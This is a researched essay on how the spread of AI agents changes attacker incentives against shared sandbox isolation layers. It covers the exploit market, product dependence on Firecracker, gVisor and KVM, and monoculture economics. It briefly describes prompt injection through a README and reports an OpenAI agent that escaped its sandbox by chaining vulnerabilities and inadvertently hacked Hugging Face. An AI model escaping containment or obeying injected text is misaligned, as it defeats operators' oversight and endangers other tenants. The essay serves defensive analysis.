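# How widespread agent deployment changes attacker incentives against isolation layers

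## Isolation layers and the trade in exploits

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can search files, call other services, and run code it has written or downloaded. Usually nobody checks that code before it runs, so a careful operator puts the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the code away from the rest of the machine and from anyone else's work on it. The software or hardware that confines the code is called an isolation layer, and many operators rely on the same one. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its Lambda service on Firecracker, its open-source program for running small virtual machines. According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker.

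A flaw in Firecracker that lets code inside one sandbox take over the computer underneath might work against customers of all three companies. An attacker could pay once to find it and use it many times, which seems to make it a better investment than a flaw in one operator's private system. But everyone who depends on Firecracker has a reason to help find the flaw first, and one fix protects them all. An attacker who wants an agent's data may also have easier ways to get it than breaking out of a virtual machine. How these pressures balance as agents spread depends on which defenses code must get past to escape a sandbox, and on who would pay for a way to do it.

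### Why agents need confinement

Ordinary software follows paths its programmers set in advance, but an agent chooses its next action based on the text it has just read, some of which an attacker may have written. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README, the file that introduces a software project. If the README contains unusual instructions, the agent may act on them in ways the operator didn't anticipate. This is called prompt injection. Models also make mistakes, so things can go wrong even when no attacker wrote any of the text the agent read. Prasakis mentions agents that install malware after hallucinating a software package's name.

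What turned an agent hostile hardly matters to the design of a sandbox. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the cause. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, similarly assumes that someone may manipulate an agent into running malicious commands. The deployment relies on the sandbox to keep those commands away from the host (the computer on which the sandbox runs) and from the files in other containers (separately confined groups of programs that run beside it).

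Many people run AI coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a Zurich startup community, and Georgia Tech forums, so the figure is anecdotal and not a reliable estimate for users in general.

### The kinds of isolation layer

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs request its services through system calls. An escape is an exploit that lets code inside a sandbox act on the host or on another sandbox. Attackers traditionally build one by finding a system call that the host's kernel mishandles. Isolation layers differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

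**Operating-system rules on a process** leave the most within reach of the confined program. The operator runs the agent's code as a normal program, with rules about which directories it may read, which domains it may contact and which system calls it may make. This adds very little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a tool of this type, aims for a startup time under 10 milliseconds and argues that heavier isolation is disproportionate for a Python script that finishes in 50. But the confined program can still call the same kernel that enforces the rules. It can escape through one exploitable flaw in whatever part of the kernel the rules leave open, or through a gap in the rules themselves. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Tight rules help, but a sandbox that has to run nearly any program must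 leave most of the kernel open.

**A container** is a group of processes with its own view of the filesystem, the network and the other running programs. It still shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all the containers on that host. Anthropic rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent", which seems fair, since a lot depends on configuration. The container tool Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an operator can block more, remove administrative privileges and cut off the network.

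**A user-space kernel** is a program that answers a sandbox's system calls so that few of them reach the host kernel. gVisor is the main example. Its developers reimplemented the Linux system-call interface, along with filesystems and a network stack, in Go, a programming language that prevents the most common class of memory errors. When a sandboxed program requests its own process number, gVisor answers from its own table without involving the host kernel. When a request does need the host, gVisor makes its own calls from a short list, which by default excludes creating new network sockets.

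To escape, code inside a gVisor sandbox has to defeat gVisor first and then the host kernel, using only the few system calls available to gVisor. The two share no code, so one bug is unlikely to compromise both. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, a guide for users of the container-management system Kubernetes, notes that an attacker who breaks out of the container has only reached gVisor's kernel.

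This isolation slows some programs down. According to Anthropic's figures, simple system calls run about twice as slowly, and programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times more slowly, while pure computation is almost unaffected. The delay may matter less for agents than for most programs, because agents spend so much time waiting for a model. In the healthcare deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, and the model then took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

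**A virtual machine** has its own complete kernel, and the processor helps enforce the boundary around it. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and Firecracker runs on top of it. To reach the host, an attacker who has taken over the kernel inside a virtual machine still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks, network cards and other hardware for the virtual machine. This imitation code is a weak point because, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, it can be more complex than a simple system call, and the part that runs outside the host kernel often has no sandbox of its own.

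**A microVM** is a virtual machine with only a few devices, so it starts fast and exposes less of the code that imitates devices. Firecracker has a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resets, and AWS says it starts in under 125 milliseconds. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a vendor's blog post, stresses that the hardware boundary is exactly the same as in any other virtual machine on KVM. A flaw in KVM could therefore threaten both full virtual machines and microVMs, while a flaw in an imitated device affects only products that include that device.

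Specialists disagree about whether virtual machines are always the safer choice. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker as the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's developers, who have an obvious stake, argue that virtualisation hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself and that what matters is how much host code the sandbox can reach. Anthropic rates both "excellent (with correct setup)". There is much less disagreement that both isolate better than an ordinary container.

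All of these isolation layers have two weaknesses. First, the layers on a given machine share its processor, so side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces that one program leaves in the hardware, can work from inside a virtual machine as well as a container. Second, no layer removes access that the operator has granted. Without escaping, a hijacked agent can use every file, password and connection that its sandbox allows.

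### How a flaw comes to be worth money

Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) that debates about exploit prices go wrong because people lump together several different goods. A mistake in gVisor's code is only a flaw until someone works out how to use it, and most flaws never get that far. A program that reliably uses the flaw to take control of gVisor is a working exploit, but its owner still has to get past the host kernel. Adding a second exploit, for the host kernel, creates an exploit chain that leads from the sandbox to the machine. The final buyer probably has no interest in gVisor and wants access to a target, meaning its data, its passwords or a lasting foothold.

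Each isolation layer can add another exploit to the chain an attacker needs. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the exploit market based on about thirty expert interviews, found that governments prefer to buy full chains. Some chains have been getting longer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of attacks, describes several chains from 2025 with three or more flaws each and attributes to them part of the rise in flaws used against phones.

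A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the software's maintainers don't know about it. (Google's analysts count a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public.) *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from one private group that served as a stand-in for a state's arsenal. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's flaws. These are old figures from a single collection, and Ellis thinks they almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026.

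Each use of a zero-day gives defenders a chance to notice it, and maintainers can then write a patch. Ellis compares a vulnerability to a financial option that loses value over time. Discovery can leave attackers worse off than if they had no exploit, because it may reveal who they are and how they work. Even an unnoticed exploit needs upkeep, because routine updates can break it by accident. RAND found that minor updates arrive on average every 20 days for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

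After the patch, the flaw is an n-day, a flaw that is publicly known or fixed but still present on machines that nobody has updated. It is worth less than before, but often still a lot. Ellis recounts that in 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server two days before Microsoft learned of it. Within 24 hours of the public patch, several other Chinese groups were exploiting it too. Charrier and colleagues see the gap between disclosure and widespread exploitation shrinking, which gives operators less time to install a fix.

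Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one set of iPhone exploits through successive users. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a spyware company's customer was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. The kit held 23 exploits in five full chains, and Apple had fixed at least one of the flaws a year before Google first saw the kit. It doesn't work on the latest version of the iPhone's software. Google could not establish how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active second-hand market. According to the security firm iVerify, the kit's use was the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones (The Hacker News, 2026). Phones are very different from agent sandboxes, but the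 case shows that an exploit can attract new users well after its best customers would have stopped using it.

### Who wants exploits, and for what

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Among those whose users they could identify, spyware firms and their customers used more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time. A spyware firm spreads the cost of one exploit chain over many government clients, so it wants chains that keep working for as long as possible. These firms concentrate on phones and browsers, and it isn't obvious that an escape from a cloud sandbox would fit their business.

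It would fit a state better. Espionage groups want quiet, lasting access, and those linked to China, which used at least ten of the year's zero-days, favour network equipment that defenders find hard to monitor. States also differ in how they buy. DeSombre Bernsen describes American agencies paying for expensive, stealthy, highly reliable exploits, while China hands operations to contractors and gets more use out of n-days. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* explains that Chinese law helps with supply by giving the state first access to newly found flaws.

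Criminals want money, and they compare an exploit with other ways to get it. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine of the 2025 zero-days to confirmed or likely criminal groups. Ellis expects a ransomware gang to be equally happy with a zero-day, an n-day or a stolen password if each gets it into the same network. A flaw that opened many companies' sandboxes at once could appeal to such a gang, but only if finding or buying it cost less than getting the passwords.

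**Exploit brokers** buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, for allegedly acquiring eight hacking tools stolen from the American defence contractor L3Harris. The Record reported that the company marketed to customers outside NATO and to foreign intelligence agencies, and MeriTalk reported that it had offered rewards for exploits of American software. DeSombre Bernsen said on a Lawfare podcast that a researcher who sells through a broker may never learn who uses the exploit, and that middlemen sometimes sell to other middlemen.

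**Researchers who work for bounties** look for the same flaws but report them to people who will fix them. Vendors and contests pay bounties for these reports, and may do so even without a complete exploit chain. A researcher who finds a flaw in an isolation layer can therefore choose between buyers, and that choice determines whether the flaw is fixed or left open for someone to use.

An agent itself may also look for a way out of its sandbox while pursuing a task. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that escaped by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, reached the internet and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

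## How few isolation layers agents depend on

How much a single exploit could compromise depends on how many different isolation layers agents use. Companies offer dozens of products for running agents' code, but the best-known ones build on a handful of isolation technologies, which depend on even fewer kernels and hypervisors.

### Which layer each product uses

Firecracker is the most common choice among companies that rent out sandboxes over the internet. E2B gives every agent session its own Firecracker microVM. The hosting companies Vercel and Fly.io do the same (Vercel, *Understanding Sandboxes*; Fly.io, *Agents need their own computer*). AWS now also sells direct access to Firecracker through Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or AI.

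Others have chosen gVisor. Modal, a cloud provider for AI work, runs its customers' jobs in gVisor and points out that Google uses it in two of its cloud services. A comparison of 15 sandbox platforms on the blog of LogRocket, a software company, also lists gVisor as the layer under Google's Agent Sandbox.

Labels can mislead about how a sandbox is isolated. The sandbox provider Daytona promises each sandbox a dedicated kernel in *Sandboxes*, but adds that sandboxes run as Linux containers by default. According to Daytona's *Isolation*, only the optional virtual machines have their own kernel. LogRocket lists Cloudflare's main sandbox as a container, while Cloudflare's *Sandboxes* describes a choice between Linux virtual machines and "isolated Workers". Workers run in isolates, which keep programs apart inside a single process.

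Coding agents that run on a developer's own computer tend to use lighter protection. Anthropic's Claude Code has an optional sandbox mode that uses the operating system's own restrictions, through bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. Prasakis puts the built-in sandbox of OpenAI's Codex in the same broad group, which relies on the operating system or a programming language instead of a virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes is an exception because it gives each agent a microVM on the developer's machine. Docker wrote its own program for running microVMs because Firecracker has no native support for macOS or Windows (Docker, *Why MicroVMs*, 2026).

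| Product | Where it runs | Default isolation layer | What the layer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Cloud | Firecracker microVM | KVM |
| Vercel Sandbox | Cloud | Firecracker microVM | KVM |
| Fly.io Sprites | Cloud | Firecracker microVM | KVM |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Cloud | Firecracker microVM | KVM |
| Modal | Cloud | gVisor | Linux kernel |
| Google Agent Sandbox | Cloud | gVisor | Linux kernel |
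| Daytona | Cloud | Container | Linux kernel |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Cloud | Virtual machine or isolate, as the customer chooses | A hypervisor, or the V8 JavaScript engine |
| Docker Sandboxes | User's computer | Docker's own microVM | KVM, Apple's Hypervisor framework or Windows Hypervisor Platform |
| Claude Code | User's computer | Operating-system rules, if sandbox mode is on | Linux or macOS kernel |
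| Codex | User's computer | Operating-system rules | Kernel of the user's system |

### Counting at three levels

Ten of the eleven products use five isolation technologies: Firecracker, gVisor, ordinary containers, Docker's microVMs and operating-system rules. Those five depend on the kernels and hypervisors of Linux, macOS and Windows. The eleventh product, Cloudflare, is hard to classify because it offers two very different layers.

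The concentration is greater in the cloud. The seven remaining cloud products use only Firecracker, gVisor and containers, all of which run on Linux. KVM, which Firecracker uses, is part of the Linux kernel, so all seven products depend on some part of that kernel.

Even the count of products overstates how varied the field is, because some products run on top of others. The AI security company Dreadnode runs each of its hosted sandboxes in an E2B microVM, according to Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access*. E2B in turn runs its standard service on Google Cloud.

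KVM recurs because Firecracker supplies only the emulated devices and relies on KVM for the rest of the boundary. Firecracker's main alternatives divide the work the same way. Kata Containers, for example, puts containers inside small virtual machines and lets the operator choose which program runs those machines. One option is QEMU, an older, more general program that can emulate many kinds of hardware. Kubernetes instructions for Kata with QEMU begin with a check that KVM is available, and the Kubernetes guide to Kata with Firecracker lists KVM as a "hard requirement". An operator who replaces Firecracker with QEMU therefore changes the emulated devices but keeps the same hypervisor, KVM.

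gVisor doesn't need KVM, but it still depends on the host kernel for the system calls that it makes itself.

Services that depend on the same kernel can be exposed to different flaws in it. Code in a Firecracker microVM can probe KVM, which code in a container normally can't reach, so a flaw in KVM could threaten the four Firecracker services in the table without affecting Daytona's containers. The bottom level of the count gives the number of programs that defenders have to keep secure, but it overstates how much a single exploit would expose.

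The exceptions to Linux's dominance are mostly on personal computers. Docker Sandboxes uses KVM on Linux, Apple's Hypervisor framework on macOS, and Microsoft's Windows Hypervisor Platform, part of the Hyper-V family, on Windows. Prasakis built SideKernel on Apple's virtualization software too. Apple's share of local agents could be large, since 41 of the 68 coding-agent users in the SideKernel survey worked on macOS. Xen, which Unikraft names alongside KVM as an example of a hypervisor, doesn't appear in the table.

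Some operators mix layers on purpose. The hosting company Northflank uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, another program for running small virtual machines, and adds Firecracker or gVisor when a job needs it (Bunea, 2026, *What is a sandbox?*). That gives Northflank more variety than most, although Cloud Hypervisor also commonly runs on KVM.

Larger lists show a similar pattern. Firecracker is the most common named default in LogRocket's comparison, used by five of the 15 platforms. Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis tabulated, 12 use virtual machines, seven share the host's kernel, and three use a language runtime or offer a mixture. Prasakis was looking for products similar to SideKernel, though, so microVMs are probably overrepresented in that list.

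### How many sandboxes there are

E2B publishes the most detailed figures. According to the timeline in *The open-source, secure environment*, E2B's customers were starting 40,000 sandboxes a month in March 2024 and more than 15 million a month at some point in 2025. The total passed one billion on June 3, 2026, and two billion in October, and is now more than three billion. The first billion took just over three years from the project's start, and the third took about two months at most.

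A single customer can account for much of a provider's sandbox use. Arena, a site that compares AI models, runs 600,000 sandboxes a day, according to E2B. That is about 18 million a month, more than the 15 million mark that E2B's entire customer base passed in 2025.

These figures are cumulative starts, and most of the sandboxes no longer exist. The number running at any moment depends on how long each one lasts. If Arena's sandboxes lasted five minutes each, Vercel's default time limit, only about 2,100 would be running at once. Rogo, which makes AI tools for financial institutions, runs 10,000 to 15,000 at once on E2B, so it may have more exposed at a given moment than a customer with far more starts. To an attacker who escapes onto a host, the sandboxes running and the data still stored there matter much more than the billions of sandboxes that have already shut down.

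Other companies publish figures that measure different things. AWS reports more than 15 trillion Lambda invocations a month on Firecracker. An invocation is one request to run a piece of code, and many can reuse the same microVM. The total also covers all software on Lambda, most of which presumably has nothing to do with agents. Vercel has reported 2.7 million deployments a day, each in a Firecracker microVM, but a deployment usually means building a customer's website or app.

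These figures can't be added together, and there is no public data on what share of agents runs on each layer. E2B's claim that 94 of the Fortune 100 have signed up doesn't help much in estimating those shares, because it counts any company with at least one account.

The AWS figure shows that Firecracker was protecting an enormous amount of other people's software before agents became common, so an exploit that could escape from it would have been valuable even without them. The same is true of gVisor, given its role in Google's cloud. Agents make such exploits more valuable still. They could change attackers' incentives more for the lighter sandboxes on developers' machines, which now have to contain code that an attacker may have influenced, often alongside the developer's own files.

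### Agents that run without a sandbox

A concentrated isolation layer is a useful target only if agents run behind it. The cloud services in the table run every session in a sandbox, but sandboxing is much less common on developers' own computers.

The best available evidence is still the informal survey by Prasakis. Of its 68 coding-agent users, 26 (38%) were using a separate isolation environment, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Among those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. (People could give more than one reason.) Six of the seven who had stopped also thought it wasn't worth the effort.

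The 38% figure may be too high, because a third of the coding-agent users worked in cybersecurity and Prasakis expects adoption in the wider world to be significantly lower. It may also be too low, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 users, or just under half, would have some kind of sandbox. The survey is therefore weak evidence that most coding-agent users run no sandbox, but fairly good evidence that going without one is common even among people who know about security.

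An attacker who hijacks an unconfined agent doesn't need an escape, because the agent can already reach whatever its user can. An escape is useful only against confined agents, and those in the survey were also fairly concentrated on a few isolation layers. Of the 26 people using a separate environment, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and nine used a full virtual machine.

### Why operators choose the same layers

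**Start-up time** used to favour containers. An agent may need a new sandbox for every task, and Docker argues that developers will skip a sandbox if it is slow. But microVMs have largely caught up. LogRocket timed how long new sandboxes on several platforms took to run their first command. E2B's Firecracker microVMs took 717 milliseconds, slightly less than Daytona's containers at 742. Modal, which uses gVisor, took 2,437. Vercel also uses Firecracker but took 1,852, so the systems around the isolation layer seem to matter more than the layer itself.

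Speed may also matter less to developers than Docker thinks. Only four of the 33 current and former sandbox users in the SideKernel survey complained that their sandbox was slow. Eight had trouble with networking, and eight complained about having to set up their tools from scratch.

The cost of running sandboxes depends heavily on how many fit on one machine. A Firecracker microVM adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, and one host can start up to 150 a second, according to project figures reported in Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that microVMs hold on to memory while idle, whereas gVisor returns it to the host.

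gVisor also works inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. Running Firecracker there requires nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another, and not every cloud machine allows it. A company that doesn't control its own hardware therefore has a practical reason to choose gVisor, whatever it thinks of the security arguments.

**Compatibility** affects which isolation layer a provider chooses. Coding agents often need to build and run their own containers, which is easier in a virtual machine than inside another container. Modal is testing virtual machines as an alternative to gVisor for this reason. *VM Sandboxes* explains that a real Linux kernel lets Docker behave normally and supports system features that Modal's gVisor sandboxes lack. If many customers switch, Modal will depend more on a hypervisor and less on gVisor.

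However, many AI programs need graphics processors (GPUs), which some virtual machine services don't offer. Modal's virtual machines don't support them, and Daytona provides them through containers. Of the four Firecracker services in LogRocket's comparison, three offer no GPUs and the fourth, Fly.io, offers limited access. As long as that remains true, some agents will stay on containers and gVisor even if everyone agrees that microVMs are safer.

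Reputation may be the hardest advantage for a newcomer to match. Buyers can ask who else relies on an isolation layer much more easily than they can test whether it withstands hostile code. AWS advertises that its new agent sandboxes use the same technology as Lambda, and Modal mentions Google when it explains its choice of gVisor. Writing a new layer is also expensive, and Docker did so only after closely examining the existing options. Each company that adopts an established layer makes it look safer to the next, so the market could keep concentrating even if the leading layers had no technical advantage.

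## The view that concentration attracts attack

If operators keep choosing the same few isolation layers, each flaw in one of them will expose more sandboxes. Security researchers were arguing about dependence on shared software long before anyone ran AI agents, when nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows.

### The argument about Windows

A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws. The term comes from farming. In 1970 more than 70% of American farmers grew the same variety of corn, and a blight that this variety was vulnerable to destroyed over 15% of North America's crop, according to Rosenzweig's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (2021).

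*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows had become a monoculture too. Every copy had the same flaws, so a program that broke into one Windows computer could break into the next without guessing what it would find there. Each computer it took over could then attack others, which the paper called cascade failure. Its examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another). When Slammer struck, a patch for the flaw it used had been available for six months, but many computers still lacked it.

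A backup computer protects against random faults because it probably won't fail at the same moment as the original, but it doesn't help against a cascade if it has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that protection required running different kinds of software. They proposed that no operating system should have more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

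That argument is mainly about damage. In *Monoculture*, a shorter article from the same year, Geer also discussed how attackers choose targets, claiming that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew a near-monopoly of the attacks. Geer appealed to "real data" but gave no figures.

Bruce Schneier, another of the seven, has since criticised the monoculture argument, but he also gave one of the clearest accounts of why shared flaws appeal to attackers. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room and pass the method on to people with no skill. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) compares such flaws to floods, which hit a whole neighbourhood at once. The comparison is incomplete because attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest defences.

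*CyberInsecurity* should be read in the context of the dispute over Microsoft's market power. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, although it wrote that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Much of the paper is also specific to Windows. It estimates, from the amount of code in Windows, that the system had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That estimate can't be applied to a program as small as Firecracker. The point about shared flaws still holds, because even well-made software has some flaws.

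### Threat, vulnerability and impact

Geer returned to the subject 17 years later in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020). The paper defines the overall risk to an organisation as the product of threat (the chance that someone attacks it), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the damage if it does).

Concentration mostly shifts attacks from users of rarer products to users of the dominant one, because attackers go where the reward is greatest. Geer, Jardine and Leverett also list two effects that bear on the trade in exploits. A flaw in a widely used platform is worth more to an attacker, and code shared between systems lets attackers develop malware more cheaply for the same reward or a larger one.

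Concentration has a mixed effect on vulnerability. A large provider can hire better defenders and learn from the greater number of attacks it sees, but it also has to withstand them. In one of the paper's examples, a defence that stops 99.9% of attacks has a 63% chance of stopping all of the first 459, but only about a 1% chance of stopping all of the first 4,600. A small firm whose defences stop 75% of attacks would still gain by moving to that provider, as long as the provider faces no more than 287 attacks for each one the firm would have faced alone.

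In these sums, every attempt is an independent draw, which suits phishing emails better than attempts to escape a microVM. If Firecracker has no flaw that a technique can exploit, the technique will fail however often it is tried. Popularity attracts more people with different techniques, but it's hard to say how quickly that raises the odds of an escape. The sums also reverse when an attacker has to get through several barriers in a row, as Geer, Jardine and Leverett acknowledge. gVisor is designed this way. If two independent barriers each stopped 90% of attacks, together they would stop 99%.

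Concentration most obviously does harm by increasing the impact of an attack. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, disrupted 69 internet companies at once. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used a flaw in Windows to hit about 200,000 devices in well over 100 countries. Among incidents the paper cites, the median cost was $77,200 when one organisation was involved and $999,500 when several were.

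The two examples involve different kinds of concentration, and sandboxes have both. Dyn was a single provider, as E2B is for its customers. WannaCry exploited software that many separate organisations ran, as many companies run Firecracker. An attacker who found a flaw in Firecracker would still have to get code running at each company to exploit it there.

Geer, Jardine and Leverett chose their cases largely because good data existed, and they write that the cases don't show that concentration always has these effects.

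### From Windows to sandboxes

The 2003 argument was about operating systems and the 2020 paper was about the internet in general, so applying either to agent sandboxes is an inference. Geer and colleagues did invite such inferences, since they expected their comments to hold for any company as dominant as Microsoft.

Nobody seems to have published the full argument as it applies to sandboxes, though a few works come close. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "cascading infection through shared infrastructure" among the ways that agents working across organisations could fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", but the shared component is the language model, so agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compare the security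 of five sandbox products in detail, but they assume a single operator running code on its own machines. That excludes services that run strangers' sandboxes side by side, where one escape could do the most damage.

The point about shared flaws transfers fairly well, although two products with the same isolation layer may run different versions of it and so may not have identical flaws. The version of Firecracker that E2B's self-hosted software installs by default had gone 399 days without an update when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked. It would lack any flaws that newer versions introduced but might still have ones they fixed.

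The cascade argument applies less well to isolation layers. Slammer could spread from one Windows computer to the next on its own, but code that escapes from a microVM reaches one host and needs another way to get to the next. Agents could conceivably provide one, because they read text that other agents have written, and a malicious instruction that hijacks one agent may hijack others built on the same model. An attacker would then be exploiting a monoculture of models to get into the sandboxes and a monoculture of isolation layers to get out of them. That is speculation, and the case for worrying about concentrated isolation layers assumes only that attackers compare what an exploit costs with what it brings in.

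### The attacker's calculation

A simple formula captures the comparison:

Gain = (targets reached × chance of success × value per target) − fixed cost of the exploit

The argument has the same form as the one in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), which tries to explain why most people escape most attacks even when they neglect basic precautions.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 targets, each worth $2,000 to an attacker. An exploit for any one isolation layer costs $400,000 and works half the time.

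| Layer's market share | Targets reached | Expected income | Gain after paying for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | 500 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 400 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 20% | 200 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |

Attacking a layer with 60% of the market is profitable, but if five layers have 20% each, attacking any of them loses money. An attacker who bought exploits for all five would spend $2 million to earn $1 million. Splitting the market this way makes the attacks unprofitable without fixing any flaws. This is the best argument for diversity, but it can easily fail. The limit of one half that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems wouldn't be strict enough here, because a layer with 50% of the market is still worth attacking.

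Growth in the number of targets is a bigger problem. The attacker breaks even at 400 targets, which is 40% of the market only because the example has 1,000. If the total rose to 3,000 and nothing else changed, a layer with a 20% share would have 600 targets and be as attractive as the 60% layer was before. Diversity would have delayed the attack without preventing it. A cheaper exploit would have a similar effect, because the attacker would need fewer targets to break even.

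An attacker who can afford only one exploit will also care about which layer offers the highest return. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) describes an example from Adam O'Donnell in which Windows runs on 85% of personal computers and Apple's system runs on 4%. If Apple's system stops 80% of attacks, attackers would still do better against Windows unless Windows stopped more than 99%. A dominant product can therefore be much more secure than its rivals and still attract all the attacks.

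In Arce's own model, users can react by switching products. With two products, the ratio of their market shares settles at the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. To hold 80% of the market, a product would have to be one-sixteenth as vulnerable as its rival. If sandboxes worked like this, a popular layer that neglected security would lose market share. But the model assumes that users can tell how vulnerable each product is, and buyers of sandboxes mostly can't.

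The formula leaves out the work that each victim requires. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley stresses that getting into a computer is different from getting money out of it. Suppose the attacker in the invented example has to spend $500 of effort on each target, perhaps to work out what is there and how to sell it. The 60% layer then nets $300,000, which no longer covers the cost of the exploit. At $1,000 per target, no market share is large enough, because each attack costs as much as it earns on average.

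### What agents add to the value of a target

The result also depends heavily on the invented $2,000. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* mentions a market in which criminals reportedly paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers. At the top price, the 300 successful break-ins at the 60% layer would have earned $54 in total. Those are old prices for ordinary computers, and an empty sandbox may be worth even less.

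Agents are probably worth more to attackers because operators give them what they need to work. A coding agent has its user's source code, and often passwords or access keys for other services. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls the credentials and permissions available in an agent's environment "ambient authority" and treats them as a key risk. It pays particular attention to agents in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release a company's software, because a pipeline can give an agent much wider powers. An attacker who controlled such an agent might be able to tamper with the software the company sends to its customers.

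Not all of this makes an escape more valuable, since an attacker can misuse a hijacked agent's access without leaving the sandbox. An escape adds access to what lies outside it. Blaxel's *What is container escape and how do you avoid it?* warns that an attacker who escapes a container can reach the host machine, its credentials and every other customer on that machine. Blaxel has a commercial interest in the subject, but NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* gives the same reason for requiring virtual machines around agents that write and run their own code.

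Agents can damage a shared kernel even when nobody is attacking it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), about the sandbox system the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train agents, describes an agent that crashed the kernel when an ordinary file search command triggered a bug in it. A crash is much less serious than a takeover, but it shows how exposed a shared kernel can be to code that nobody has checked.

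The number of customers sharing a host can affect the attacker's calculation more than the isolation layer's market share does. Suppose each host in the invented example holds 50 customers' agents and a successful escape exposes all of them. Each host is then worth $100,000 to the attacker, who recovers the cost of the exploit after attacking eight. Even an unpopular layer probably runs on more than eight hosts. Hosts may also become more crowded. Unikraft advertises room for hundreds of thousands of idle agents on one machine, while other systems hold a few hundred. If an escape could expose those agents' stored data, splitting the market among more isolation layers would do little to deter attackers.

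Operators can make a target less valuable by giving agents access to less. Docker says that in Docker Sandboxes, credentials never cross the boundary of the virtual machine. This keeps them from a hijacked agent, which is probably a more common danger than an escape. But the credentials still exist outside the sandbox, and if they are on the developer's own computer, an attacker who escapes could reach them. The design may therefore make an escape more valuable relative to hijacking alone, even though it makes the user safer overall.

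### Attackers who want one target

Everything so far assumes an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are. Herley's 2010 paper separates attacks that take barely more effort as the number of victims grows from attacks that take effort for each victim. We can call attackers who use the first kind volume attackers and those who use the second kind targeted attackers. Adding a victim takes a volume attacker so little effort that, as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "You attack everyone as often as possible".

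Targeted attackers who want money have trouble finding victims worth the effort when there are few of them. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker would need a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among everyone else. A criminal who escapes onto a shared host faces the same problem if most of the sandboxes there hold nothing of value, so customers with something worth stealing get some protection from being hard to pick out.

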